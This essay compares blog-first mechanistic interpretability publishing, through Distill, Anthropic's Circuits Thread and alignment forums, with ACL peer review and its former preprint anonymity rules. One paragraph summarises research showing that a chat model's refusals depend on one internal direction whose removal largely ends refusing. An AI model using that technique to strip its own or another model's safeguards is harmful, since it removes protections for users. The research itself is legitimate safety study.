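# Blog-first interpretability research and peer-reviewed NLP venues

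## The two publishing systems and the communities that used them

Interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. Two groups have done much of this work on language models, the networks behind chatbots, and for years they published it differently. The older group belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its members submit papers to conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where anonymous reviewers read each paper before organizers accept or reject it. The younger group took the name mechanistic interpretability (MI) and released most of its early findings as web essays and forum posts.

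Blog-first publishing means posting research on a website or forum before, or instead of, submitting it to a reviewed venue. Some of this work did reach conferences later. The two systems differ mainly in whether outside experts can object before or after other readers see the work.

### What the researchers look for inside a model

A language model reads text and gives a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. Tokens can be whole words or pieces of words. Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each position in the text and update those numbers layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information between positions.

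The standard example of what attention heads can do is continuing a repeated sequence. Given the sequence A B A, a model tends to continue with B, whatever A and B are. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) use this case in *Mechanistic?* to show what a mechanistic explanation looks like, and credit it to a 2022 report by Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The explanation involves two heads. At the position of B, a head in an early layer copies in a record that the preceding word was A. At the final A, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the position with this record and raises the score of B, the word at that position.

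A pair like this is a small circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components that carries out a particular behavior. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) treat the network as a graph and a circuit as a subgraph containing some of its nodes and connections. A subgraph is easy to draw, but showing that the model relies on it requires an intervention.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which disables a component, for instance by replacing its output with an average over many texts. If the model stops continuing A B A with B once a head is gone, the behavior depends on that head, though ablation leaves open what the head contributes. Activation patching gets closer to an answer. Take A B A as the clean text and C B A as a corrupted one, in which there is no earlier A to copy from. The researcher runs the model on the clean text and stores what each head puts out,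 runs it on the corrupted text, and then runs the corrupted text again with one head's stored clean output swapped in. The usual yardstick is the logit difference, here the score for B minus the score for some other word. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the effect of patching component k as

Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with k patched) − F(corrupted run),

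where F is the logit difference or another measure. To invent some numbers: if F is 4 on the clean text, 0 on the corrupted text and 3 after patching, then Δ(k) is 3, and this one head restores three quarters of the effect.

A large Δ(k) is weaker evidence than it appears. Lan and colleagues warn that a badly chosen corruption can push the network into states it never enters in normal use, and that switching from logits to probabilities can change how components rank by importance. They also describe a minimality test, in which removing any single component from a proposed circuit should widen the gap between the circuit's behavior and the full model's. Two careful teams that choose different corruptions or metrics can therefore patch the same model and find different circuits. Either an appointed reviewer or a commenter has to catch such choices.

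Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also come up constantly. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to explain a model neuron by neuron. Researchers therefore train an SAE, a small network, to break the model's internal activity into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope that each feature stands for one recognizable thing. Anthropic's 2023 web essay on SAEs prompted a great deal of follow-up work.

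### Two communities with one subject

In Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, NLP interpretability took shape around 2016, when researchers began to examine what neural networks had learned about grammar. A popular method was probing, which trains a small classifier on the network's internal activity to see whether it can recover, say, each word's part of speech. Other researchers studied attention patterns or looked for single neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the subject, first met in November 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. Interpretability got its own track at the main ACL conference in 2020. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a bibliometric study of ACL and EMNLP (the other leading NLP conference), gives 2020 as the track's first year at both.

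Mechanistic interpretability (MI) started in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term in a series of essays on circuits that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021 on Distill, an online journal for interactive articles that stopped publishing later in 2021. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer and were then the dominant way of interpreting such models. The approach was new among vision researchers, but when some of the team moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, other researchers were already doing similar work there. The slides for Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper date the switch to December 2021, when Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread began, and the induction-head report to March 2022.

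The two communities had little contact. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most MI research circulated on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum (discussion sites where many participants worry about catastrophic risks from AI), on Discord and Slack servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Little of it reached arXiv, the main preprint server, let alone a conference. Some members of the alignment community, which works on keeping advanced AI under control, argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know that a parallel field was developing on sites they never visited.

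In 2023, the first self-described MI papers appeared at ICLR, a general machine-learning conference, and in 2024 the field held its first workshop at ICML, another such conference. This contact caused friction, including public complaints from NLP researchers that MI researchers were rediscovering old results. It also led NLP researchers to adopt the label "mechanistic" for their own work.

Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older community, and the NLP half of their history includes their own earlier papers. This matters little for the dates, which anyone can check. It matters more for their judgment that MI's goals and methods for language models directly continued existing NLP work, since they are crediting their own community with coming first. However, they thank Olah and Neel Nanda, another leading MI researcher, for discussing the paper with them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give much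 the same history, but they draw on Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so their version adds little independent support.

The division is also social. Saphra and Wiegreffe count a paper as mechanistic interpretability (MI) if its lead authors entered the field through the MI or alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL interpretability community. Two papers with identical methods can therefore be classified differently.

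### The route of a paper through each channel

A web essay has the shortest route to publication. The authors write it, show a draft to whomever they like, and put it online, often with interactive figures that a PDF cannot hold. A forum post needs even less preparation, and readers reply in comments below it. Those replies can amount to serious post-publication review, meaning criticism, correction and replication. Lan and colleagues regard the forums as a good precedent but complain that the useful criticism ends up scattered over Discord servers, Twitter threads and private messages, where newcomers cannot find it and where it may disappear.

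Posting a preprint on arXiv gives it a stable address and dated versions. Moderators check that a submission is a scientific paper on a suitable topic, but they do not referee its findings.

ACL conferences use double-blind review, in which manuscripts are anonymous and authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The conferences run this review in two steps through a shared service, ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Authors first submit the paper to a common pool and choose a topic area, such as "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP", which helps ARR match the paper with reviewers. Reviewers write reports, and an area chair, the senior researcher handling the paper, summarizes them in a meta-review. The authors can then commit the paper and its reviews to a conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept it, or they can revise the paper and resubmit it to ARR. A revised paper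 returns to the same reviewers where possible, with a point-by-point reply to the earlier criticism. ARR does not publish the reviews.

ACL's *Main Conference* page for 2026 lists a submission deadline of January 5, reviews on March 10, decisions on April 4, and the conference in July. A paper accepted on its first submission therefore waited just under thirteen weeks for a decision.

The general machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, take work on any kind of learning system. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists computer vision, robotics and the life sciences alongside language. ICLR matters most here because so much of its reviewing is public. For its 2027 edition, ICLR took papers until September 16, 2026 and posted the anonymous reviews on the website OpenReview on October 29. For the next two weeks, authors could reply and upload revised versions, and any logged-in reader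 could comment under their own name. Decisions are due on December 9, twelve weeks after the submission deadline. Rejected papers stay online with their reviews, and the authors' names become public whatever the outcome.

The two formal routes take about equally long and differ far more in what outsiders can see. Neither now requires authors to withhold their work during review. ICLR allows preprints and accepts work already posted online without peer review, and ACL dropped its restrictions on preprints in February 2024. Authors can post a result on a forum in March, release it as a preprint in May and submit it to a conference in September.

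| Channel | Who reads it before publication | Are reviews public? | Can authors revise it? | How others cite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web essay | Anyone the authors ask | No formal reviews | At any time | As a web page |
| Forum post | Often nobody | No formal reviews, but comments appear under the post | At any time | As a web page |
| arXiv preprint | Moderators, who do not referee the findings | No formal reviews | At any time; old versions stay online | As a preprint |
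| ACL venue through ARR | Reviewers and chairs, double-blind | No | Between review cycles and before the final version | As a conference paper |
| ICLR | Reviewers and chairs, double-blind | Yes, for rejected papers too | During public discussion and before the final version | As a conference paper; during review, by title and web address without authors' names |

Entry to the formal routes has recently become harder for people with no publication record. Each ICLR author may now be listed on at most one paper where no author has published at a recognized venue. Since October 2026, ARR has guaranteed a review only to submissions with a qualified researcher who vouches for the paper and takes on reviewing work. Both rules respond to a very large number of submissions and are not specific to interpretability, but they burden a field that has drawn many of its recruits from outside machine learning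 and let them build their reputations on forums.

### Why "blog against ACL" is often "blog against ICLR"

Most circuits papers submitted for peer review went to venues other than ACL, which complicates any attempt to judge whether MI's web essays or ACL's reviewed papers held up better. Saphra and Wiegreffe give no count, but they report that MI researchers preferred general machine-learning conferences and new workshops of their own, and that ACL and BlackboxNLP struggled to attract them despite open invitations. Nanda conceded the point at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023. An influential SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, appeared at ICLR, a general machine-learning conference, in 2024.

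Later counts show a good deal of mechanistic interpretability (MI) work at both machine learning and NLP conferences. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from six editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. On average, about 19% of these papers in each edition claimed to be mainly about MI, ranging from 8% at ICML 2023 to 30% at ICLR 2025. At ACL 2025, the share was about 27% of 108 papers. These figures are approximate, since the classifier agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of a small hand-checked sample.

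The classifier sorted papers by their stated topic, and NLP researchers had been adopting the MI label for some time, so its results don't show that the MI community had moved to ACL by 2025. Surveys also define MI differently. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, treat MI as one of seven approaches within NLP interpretability and list probing as a separate one, whereas Kowalska and Kwaśnicka count probing among MI's techniques.

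ICLR's public archive includes reviews of particular circuits papers, but those reviewers were working for a conference that covers all of machine learning. A harsh or careless ICLR review is therefore poor evidence of what reviewers would have written at ACL, which has a track specifically for interpretability. ACL's reviews are private, so readers can't check one against the other.

### Five points of comparison

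ICLR's organizers give four reasons for reviewing papers: to pick out findings that deserve wide attention, to improve the work, to show non-experts what they can trust, and to help institutions allocate jobs and money. Comments and votes on a forum can partly serve the first two purposes, but they are much less useful to a hiring committee. Given these purposes, the two ways of publishing can be compared on speed, rigor, reproducibility, claim calibration and credit.

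Publication speed is how soon other researchers can read a finished result. This is separate from how soon a competent outsider examines it, which for a forum post may happen within an afternoon or never.

Rigor is how well a paper's experiments rule out other explanations, for instance by patching with several kinds of corrupted text instead of one. Reviewers also judge other qualities, so a rejection alone does not show that a paper lacked rigor. ICLR's organizers, for example, ask whether the evidence for the main claims is convincing and whether the finding is new and important, and they call the second question entirely subjective.

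Reproducibility is whether another team can get the same result from the original code or description. Claim calibration is how closely the strength of a claim matches the evidence for it. A paper could use the same patching experiment to claim that "this head helps one small model continue repeated text" or that "this is how language models learn from context", but only the first claim would be well calibrated.

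Where researchers publish an idea directly affects the credit they get for it, in both citations and career benefits, because research databases mostly leave out blogs and forums. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large index of scholarly publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" in April 2025 and found 24 papers. They attribute the low number partly to related work that does not use the term, and partly to how much of the field had appeared only on blogs and forums.

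## Why some interpretability researchers published on the web first

Web-first interpretability research grew out of an attempt to give web essays a peer-reviewed journal. Chris Olah, who later coined the term mechanistic interpretability, wrote a blog about deep learning. Its articles had more than two million views, and some university courses used them. In March 2017, Olah stopped writing such articles for the blog to co-edit a new journal, Distill. In a farewell post on the blog colah (2017), Olah attributed the move partly to insecurity. Most of the blog explained other people's discoveries, and this work often felt illegitimate in a field that rewards discovery.

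### A journal meant to earn academic credit

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal *Distill* in its own pages. They argued that conferences and journals could not carry interactive diagrams, so research that depended on such diagrams had nowhere to appear and did not count as a real academic contribution. Distill would solve this by looking like an ordinary journal to anyone who counts publications. Y Combinator, the startup investor whose research arm backed the project, published a launch notice, *Distill an interactive visual journal for machine learning research*, which mentions a serial number, registration with the citation service CrossRef and a listing in Google Scholar.

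Olah also wanted a neutral place to publish joint work. On a personal blog, most of the credit goes to the owner. Company blogs leave out collaborators from elsewhere and often play down individual contributors. Distill would list authors and affiliations at the top, as a paper does.

Both arguments are compatible with peer review, and Distill had reviewers. Its submission page describes the process. Authors built the article as a web page and put the files in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. An editor took roughly one to four weeks to decide whether the submission was a fit. Outside reviewers then took about one to three months and raised their objections as GitHub issues, which are discussion threads attached to the files. When the article came out, the editors made the repository public, including the reviews. Any reader could then open a new issue,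 and if the author ignored a serious one, the moderators could display it in the article's margin.

The journal Distill gave reviewers a worksheet for scoring, from 1 to 5, how well the evidence supported the claims, how critically the article examined its own limitations, and how easily someone else could replicate or falsify the results. The journal welcomed conjecture if authors presented it as conjecture. Its submission rules also stated that an article's high-level description should match its results. The worksheet shows only what the editors asked for, and some reviewers may have filled it in carelessly.

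Publishing in Distill was slow. The official timetable ran from about five weeks to four months, a range that includes the thirteen weeks an ACL author now waits for a first decision. The editors also warned that writing an article often took more than 100 hours. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus told prospective authors to expect both the writing and the review to take about twice as long as for a conference paper, but still recommended the experience. By August 2018, according to Distill (2018), the journal had published twelve papers. They averaged 23 citations each, though the editors acknowledged that a small journal can more easily publish only papers that attract attention.

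### Invited critics and the circuits thread

Distill's most thorough check on a finding began after the finding was public. In May 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues released a paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. They proposed that these examples exploit patterns that people cannot perceive but that do predict the right answer. Distill invited other researchers to test and dispute this, and three months later it published six comments with the original team's replies in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

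Olah and Ludwig Schubert organized the exchange. Some respondents were already working on the results, and the organizers approached others as experts on the subject. Several spent weeks on the exchange. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially skeptical, independently replicated one of the main experiments. Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that seemed to be plain model errors, with no useful pattern behind them. The original team ran new experiments in response and used the exchange to clear up misunderstandings and state its claims more precisely.

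Reviewing is rarely better than this, but the paper was unusual because it had already caused intense discussion and its authors had released their code, models and datasets. The experiment gives no evidence that a typical paper would attract six critics with weeks to work on it.

The essays that founded mechanistic interpretability (MI) appeared under a looser editorial arrangement. The organizers of Distill's Circuits thread explained on its introductory page that this research naturally fit short articles on one circuit or a small family of features, which was too little for a normal machine-learning paper. They asked readers to treat the articles as early-stage exploration, published critical comments from experts in neighboring fields alongside them, and ran an open Slack channel for discussion. Although Distill was a peer-reviewed journal, previous authors in the thread decided which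 new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only when they disagreed. The organizers said the format was an experiment and might turn out to be terrible.

### Why Distill stopped

On July 2, 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite, and the hiatus did become indefinite. Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the announcement, which is unusually candid about the journal's failures.

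The editors no longer believed the theory on which they had founded the journal. In their experience, institutions open to unusual publications took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and a journal's backing did not persuade conservative ones. They had also misjudged what held authors back. Few people had the necessary scientific skills, design skills and time, and a venue could not change that. The editors gave no figures for either claim, but they were well placed to judge and had no obvious motive to call their own project a disappointment.

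The editors' workload was the more immediate problem. In 2018 they estimated that mentoring took 20 to 80 hours per article, and they dropped it from their official policy. In 2021 they recalled spending more than 50 hours on some early articles, redesigning diagrams and improving the prose, which is comparable to writing a short article. The work was unpaid and came on top of their regular jobs, and several of them burned out.

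Mentoring also compromised the editors' independence. An editor who had championed an article for months still had to accept or reject it. Grateful authors sometimes offered the editor co-authorship, which would have been a fair reward but an obvious conflict of interest. Because few people wrote in this style, editors wrote a noticeable share of Distill's articles themselves. Critics called the journal a vehicle for promoting its editors, even though someone independent of the author decided whether to publish each of these articles. Distill eventually withheld several editor articles that its team thought valuable.

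These are good reasons to close Distill but much weaker reasons to avoid conferences, because conference reviewers don't redraw diagrams for authors. To justify avoiding conferences, the editors needed an argument against formal review in general, and they conceded that it has many benefits. They accepted that journal-led review can protect readers from misinformation and results that don't reproduce, and can save them time by filtering out poor papers. They also accepted that it gives junior researchers feedback they may not get elsewhere, that it pushes research groups to engage with each other's criticism, and that double-blind review may make the process fairer. But they doubted that traditional review was the best way to get these benefits, or that it was worth its drawbacks. They thought it unclear how well reviewers catch errors, and suspected that a system focused on controversial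 and important papers would catch more.

These researchers based that suspicion on the discussion articles, where respondents worked far harder than ordinary reviewers. That evidence is relevant, but critics can respond this way only after someone notices that a paper is important. Conference review is often shallow, but it also covers papers by unknown researchers.

The editors made a better case for informal review, in which authors show a draft to colleagues before releasing it. Authors want answers quickly and can press their colleagues for them, whereas an overworked conference reviewer has no such reason to hurry. Colleagues are also helping someone they know, so their advice tends to be constructive and relevant. This is plausible, but a colleague who wants to help is also less likely to conclude that the main result is wrong and the essay should not be published, and the author can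 ignore one who does.

### Anthropic's graded publications

Five months after Distill's hiatus began, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic started the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. On its front page, the team explains that it would previously have submitted its articles to Distill, and that with Distill on hiatus it was copying David Ha, a researcher who had built standalone websites for individual projects. This explanation is true but omits that Olah had helped write the hiatus announcement, including its prediction that most research would move to self-publication.

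The site also departs from the Distill editors' advice. They had praised Ha's websites because the articles did not appear in a venue tied to any one author or institution. The Thread belongs to one company's research team, which is what Olah had objected to in 2017. Its major papers address half of that objection by listing in detail what each author contributed.

The Thread's authors grade their own work instead of relying on a reviewer's verdict. They present some articles as papers and others as notes, often with a qualifier such as "preliminary" or "informal". Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), for instance, introduced *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* as an informal note. The updates, which are collections of small results, rank below the notes. Anthropic's team opened *Circuits Updates* (2024) by asking readers to treat the contents like a colleague's thoughts or preliminary experiments,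 shared for a few minutes at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The team added that it would probably never write papers about some of the results.

When researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), some of its features stop responding to any input and waste computation. In that January 2024 update, the team described a technique called ghost grads for reviving these features and reported that it worked significantly better than its earlier method. In a prominent note above the item, the team now says that its views have changed and refers readers to the March update. The correction took about two months, which is less time than ICLR needs to reach a decision. In the meantime, however, anyone who adopted ghost grads was relying on a recommendation from a famous laboratory that no outside referee had examined.

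The practice continues. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the collections as monthly, and the May and June editions of *Circuits Updates* (2026) repeat the lab-meeting request word for word. The May edition includes a study of features that look alike but act differently. Two features in a model both responded to the word "green", but only one of them, when suppressed, changed the model's answer to a question about the color of grass. To test whether they could predict which feature mattered from the later features it connects to, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar features and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the later connections.

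That is a modest gain on ten examples, as the researchers acknowledged, and they called the problem far from solved. A conference reviewer would probably have asked for many more examples, and the team might then have dropped the study instead of enlarging it. A colleague on the team read the item critically and edited it, but nobody outside the company had to approve it. Readers can also easily miss the update's grade, because researchers cite it as a web page, just like one of the Thread's full papers, and the citation doesn't include the request about lab meetings.

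### Who chose the outside commenters

Some of the Thread's papers end with comments from researchers at other institutions, an idea the authors credit to Distill's discussion article. Anthropic's induction-head report of March 2022 has two such comments. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, and Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, each described finding induction heads in other models. The report's authors chose both commenters after looking for outsiders who were already studying induction heads. They also thanked Lieberum and thirteen others for detailed correspondence during the writing.

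The team's September 2022 paper on superposition drew a larger group of commenters. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. The team studied it in toy models, which are networks small enough to understand completely. The authors again invited the commenters themselves, this time asking researchers with whom they had already discussed preliminary results. The commenters included people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, and several had repeated some of the experiments.

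Some of the comments were useful even though the authors controlled the invitations. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved one small case exactly and found a kind of solution that the authors said they had not realized was possible. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the startup Conjecture, followed a suggestion in the paper and tried an SAE on artificial data, where it recovered almost exactly the features they had put in. They reported that their early attempt on a real language model was inconclusive.

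Most of the comments confirm the paper's results or build on them. Readers can't tell whether this is because the paper was sound or because its authors invited people who liked the project. Distill guarded against this problem in 2019 by having its editors, rather than the team under examination, approach the critics. The Thread has no such separation. It accepts comments long after publication, and the January 2024 update introduced a digest of recent ones because readers might otherwise miss them.

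### How review works on the forums

Lee Sharkey's group also published its SAE work on the forums, where nobody needs an invitation to comment. LessWrong is open to anyone, and its team also runs the AI Alignment Forum for a small membership. Anything a member posts on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong. Members can also promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*.

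Non-members can submit posts directly to the AI Alignment Forum. A submitted post appears immediately on LessWrong, where readers can discuss it and the author can edit it while it waits in the forum's review queue. The forum promises a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it rejects the post. ACL reviewers give much longer explanations, but they take about nine weeks.

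Many authors begin with an "epistemic status", a line or two on how confident they are and how much work went into the post. Like the Thread's grades, this is a self-assessment. Readers then comment and vote, and the votes determine a score called karma, which affects how prominently the site displays the post. The two sites keep separate karma scores, so a post can be popular on LessWrong but not among the Alignment Forum's members. Karma is a poor guide to whether a result is correct, because readers can vote for a post just because it is interesting or well written, and they can see the author's name or pseudonym.

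In the comments under the SAE report, Sharkey reported being less confident in the group's method for generating artificial data after criticism from Tom Lieberum and Ryan Greenblatt. Sharkey also agreed that undertrained autoencoders were a worry, particularly for the larger experiments, and planned to check for the problem in the next phase. A good conference review would have raised the same points, but these comments arrived during the project, when the group could still act on them, and other researchers planning similar experiments could read them too.

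Each winter, LessWrong members nominate posts from the previous calendar year for the site's annual review, write assessments of how well they have held up, and vote on the best. Members have reassessed a well-known circuits paper on indirect objects this way. Conferences do not normally return to a paper a year after accepting it, except to give a prize. But the review covers only the posts members nominate, so it misses weak posts that everyone has forgotten.

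Publishing on the web was not completely open either. AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* puts the number of people who can post without review and promote other people's work at about 50 to 100. In a discussion under the post *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, someone involved in the invitations compared members to curators. The team invited only people it trusted who had a long record of alignment research it considered good. In the same debate, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, an academic complained about having to go through LessWrong first. The academic had not wanted a review of interpretability research to appear only there, because academic readers thought of LessWrong as a place for discussing rationality.

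Anyone can publish on the forums, but a small group with shared interests decides what the specialist audience sees. An ACL area chair has comparable power over a paper, but conferences rotate the job and publish their criteria.

### The argument for not publishing at all

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) took up the alignment community's worries about publishing in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, which asked whether the field's findings might advance AI capabilities faster than they advance alignment. A better understanding of how networks operate often suggests ways to improve them, so a basic discovery could help people build more powerful models without making them safer. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that no general rule would work and that researchers should weigh the likely benefits to alignment against this risk case by case.

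Their specific example was the H3 paper, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos", which described a network design that handles long texts with less computation than standard attention. The paper credited Anthropic's induction-head report with inspiring part of its reasoning, and the paper on a follow-up design, Hyena, acknowledged the same report. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* who had discussed the matter with Hobbhahn said that worries about H3 on Twitter helped prompt the 2023 post. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* itself argues that these two papers are unlikely to do much to bring advanced AI closer. H3 therefore shows that capabilities researchers read and use interpretability essays, but it is weak evidence that this use did any harm.

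One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* rejected the idea that interpretability needs special caution. The commenter argued that researchers in any field should hold back a result if they strongly suspect it will advance capabilities. Nuclear physicists had reason to keep particular findings secret because they could see how those findings might lead to a bomb, but interpretability researchers usually have no such specific reason.

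Others wanted to share results more selectively. Another commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* thought capabilities work was easier than understanding models and attracted far more people and money, so public findings would mostly help that work. This commenter preferred invitation-only workshops. A related proposal was a network of researchers at different organizations who would promise not to use what they learned to build stronger models.

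The two sides disagreed about whether a typical interpretability result helps capabilities researchers much, and neither could measure that. Whoever was right, the risk of helping them is not a reason to choose blogs over conferences. The H3 paper drew on a web essay that had not been through a conference. A researcher who took the danger seriously would have to avoid public forums as well as ACL, and would give up most outside criticism along with the publicity.

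### Format, speed and a famous laboratory

The web format only partly explains why some researchers published on the web first. Interactive articles have advantages over PDFs. Some Distill articles, for example, came with notebooks that let readers rerun or modify the experiments in the browser, and by August 2018 more than 6,000 people had opened one, about 3% of those who had viewed these articles. But interactive articles can also be peer reviewed, as Distill's were for years. The format doesn't force authors to choose between a website and a conference either, although Distill came close to doing so by refusing work that was substantially the same as something formally published elsewhere. Anthropic's Thread has no such rule, and its authors put a PDF of the induction-head report on arXiv in September 2022.

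Speed explains more, though mainly for small results, since a finished paper can go on arXiv as quickly as on a company's website. The study of the "green" features, by contrast, might never have become a paper, and without the monthly updates other researchers would have learned of it late or not at all. Distill's editors worried in 2018 that their high standards were leading authors to hold back early findings.

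The checks that replaced formal review depend heavily on who is publishing. Anthropic could get detailed correspondence from fourteen people for one report and comments from researchers at its main competitors for another, because they badly wanted to know what it had found. An unknown author who posts on LessWrong may get an expert's objection overnight, but can't count on one. The need for academic credit also depends on who is publishing. A researcher employed at Anthropic can probably manage without conference papers more easily than a doctoral student who will soon be applying for jobs. If Distill's editors were right about conservative institutions, that student needs a conventional publication, however good the essay is.

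## ACL rules on preprints, citation and reporting, and their effect on speed and credit

Until early 2024, ACL's posting rules often made it hard for a doctoral student to both find an audience on the forums and publish a paper at an ACL conference. The rules exist to protect double-blind review. Authors leave their names off the manuscript, refer to their own earlier work in the third person, and remove identifying details from links to code. ACL tells reviewers not to try to find out who the authors are, and to search for related work only after they have read the whole paper and formed a first impression. A reviewer who learns the authors' names anyway must tell the area chair but not the other reviewers.

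These precautions don't help much if the reviewer's first search turns up a signed post announcing the same result. From 2018 to 2024, ACL tried to prevent this by restricting what authors could put online.

### The anonymity period

ACL conferences had no common policy on preprints before 2018. Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) trace the history in *The Double Bind*. Calls for papers in the 2000s did not mention online copies. Once arXiv became popular, some conferences asked authors not to post their submissions, while others, including EMNLP in 2015 and ACL in 2016, explicitly allowed it. A common rule took effect with the 2018 conference of ACL's North American chapter, NAACL.

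The rule set an anonymity period from one month before the submission deadline until the paper was accepted, rejected or withdrawn. During that time, authors could not post or update the paper online under their own names. If they did, ACL rejected the submission.

ACL defined "preprint" and "version" broadly. A preprint was any unrefereed paper that the authors posted on arXiv or elsewhere online. Two texts were versions of one paper if they had essentially the same scientific content, even if they differed in title, structure or length, so an abstract was a version of the paper it summarized. Reporting a paper's findings on LessWrong under the authors' names during the anonymity period therefore made the paper ineligible. A post about one early experiment might have been allowed, since its content was not the same. Authors could also post anonymously, but that would not have helped their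 reputations.

Authors could post their work before the anonymity period, but they had to tell the organizers about the post and leave it out of the submission, and ACL asked them not to advertise it further. ACL also barred them from updating the post, to prevent "flag planting", in which authors post a placeholder early to claim an idea and fill in the results later. The only explicit exception was for corrections to people's names. Read literally, the rule meant that if a commenter found a mistake in a post, the author could not fix it until ACL had decided on the paper, so it interfered with review on the forums as well as with publicity.

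On April 27, 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) posted *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* on the AI Alignment Forum. The post reported that a chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends on one direction, or pattern, in its internal activity, and that the model largely stops refusing when researchers erase it. It was a preview of a longer paper, which was on arXiv by June 18. ACL had already dropped the anonymity period by then, and the team took the paper to NeurIPS anyway. If the old rule had still applied and the team had wanted to submit to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the next deadline would have been June 15, because according to ACL, a new ARR cycle then began on the 15th of every even month.

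1. The anonymity period would have begun on May 15. The forum post was 18 days older, so the paper would still have been eligible.
2. From May 15, the team could not have revised the post, even to correct an error.
3. The arXiv paper, released under the authors' names around the time of the deadline, would have led ACL to reject the submission.
4. If the team had published the forum preview on May 20 instead of April 27, the preview alone would have been enough.

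NeurIPS had no such rule. Its deadline that year was May 22, so the arXiv paper came out while reviewers were assessing the anonymous version. This did the authors no harm.

In a footnote, Saphra and Wiegreffe call ACL's preprint policy "a discouraging factor" for mechanistic interpretability (MI) researchers. They offer no survey or testimony, but the claim is plausible because these researchers could choose conferences that let them post preprints whenever they liked. The policy can't explain everything, though, and habit and audience seem to have mattered too. Before mid-2023, MI researchers seldom used even arXiv, which had no anonymity period. Some months after ACL changed the rule, they still favored general machine-learning conferences, although it was too soon to judge the effect of the change.

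### What replaced the anonymity period

In ACL's *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy*, an ACL working group proposed letting authors post their submissions online and mention them, including on social media, at any time. ACL adopted the group's recommendations on January 12, 2024, after a vote of its Executive Committee, and the first deadline without an anonymity period was February 15 (ACL, 2024). Between those dates, authors submitting to the same conference could face different rules. According to NAACL's *Anonymity policy changes* (2024), authors with a paper from ARR's October 2023 cycle could post it immediately, but those with a paper in the December cycle had to wait until February 15.

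Critics of the old rule had argued that it hurt junior researchers most, because they need to be noticed and lose the most if they have to stay silent while someone else posts a similar result. Pranav and colleagues heard this complaint when they surveyed 75 NLP researchers and interviewed 14 of them in late 2025. One faculty member said the policy had slowed junior researchers down. A graduate student at a prominent institution pointed out that a well-resourced group could get around the rule by finishing a month early. Other participants disagreed strongly and said anonymity protects underrepresented people. The survey reached people through mailing lists and affinity groups, so it is better evidence of what the arguments were than of how many people held each view.

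The same researchers also checked 46,923 papers from ACL venues for an arXiv version posted before the submission deadline. They found one for 19.9% of papers in 2023, 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. The share had been rising under the old rule too, from around 8% at both the most and the least productive institutions in 2019, but it nearly doubled in the year of the change. This suggests that the anonymity period had kept many authors from posting early. By 2025 the share was 52% at the 50 most productive institutions and 36% at those ranked below 250th. The count covers only arXiv, so it can't show whether forum posts also increased.

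ACL still rewards authors who wait to release a signed preprint. Authors can promise ACL Rolling Review (ARR) not to release one until the meta-reviews are out, and ARR rejects the paper if they break the promise. In return for waiting, ACL gives anonymous submissions priority when a decision is close and reserves some awards for them. ARR says its question about preprints covers anything that reveals the authors' names, whatever the publication channel, so a signed forum post presumably counts. Posting first has little effect on a paper that reviewers clearly like, but it could decide the outcome for a borderline one.

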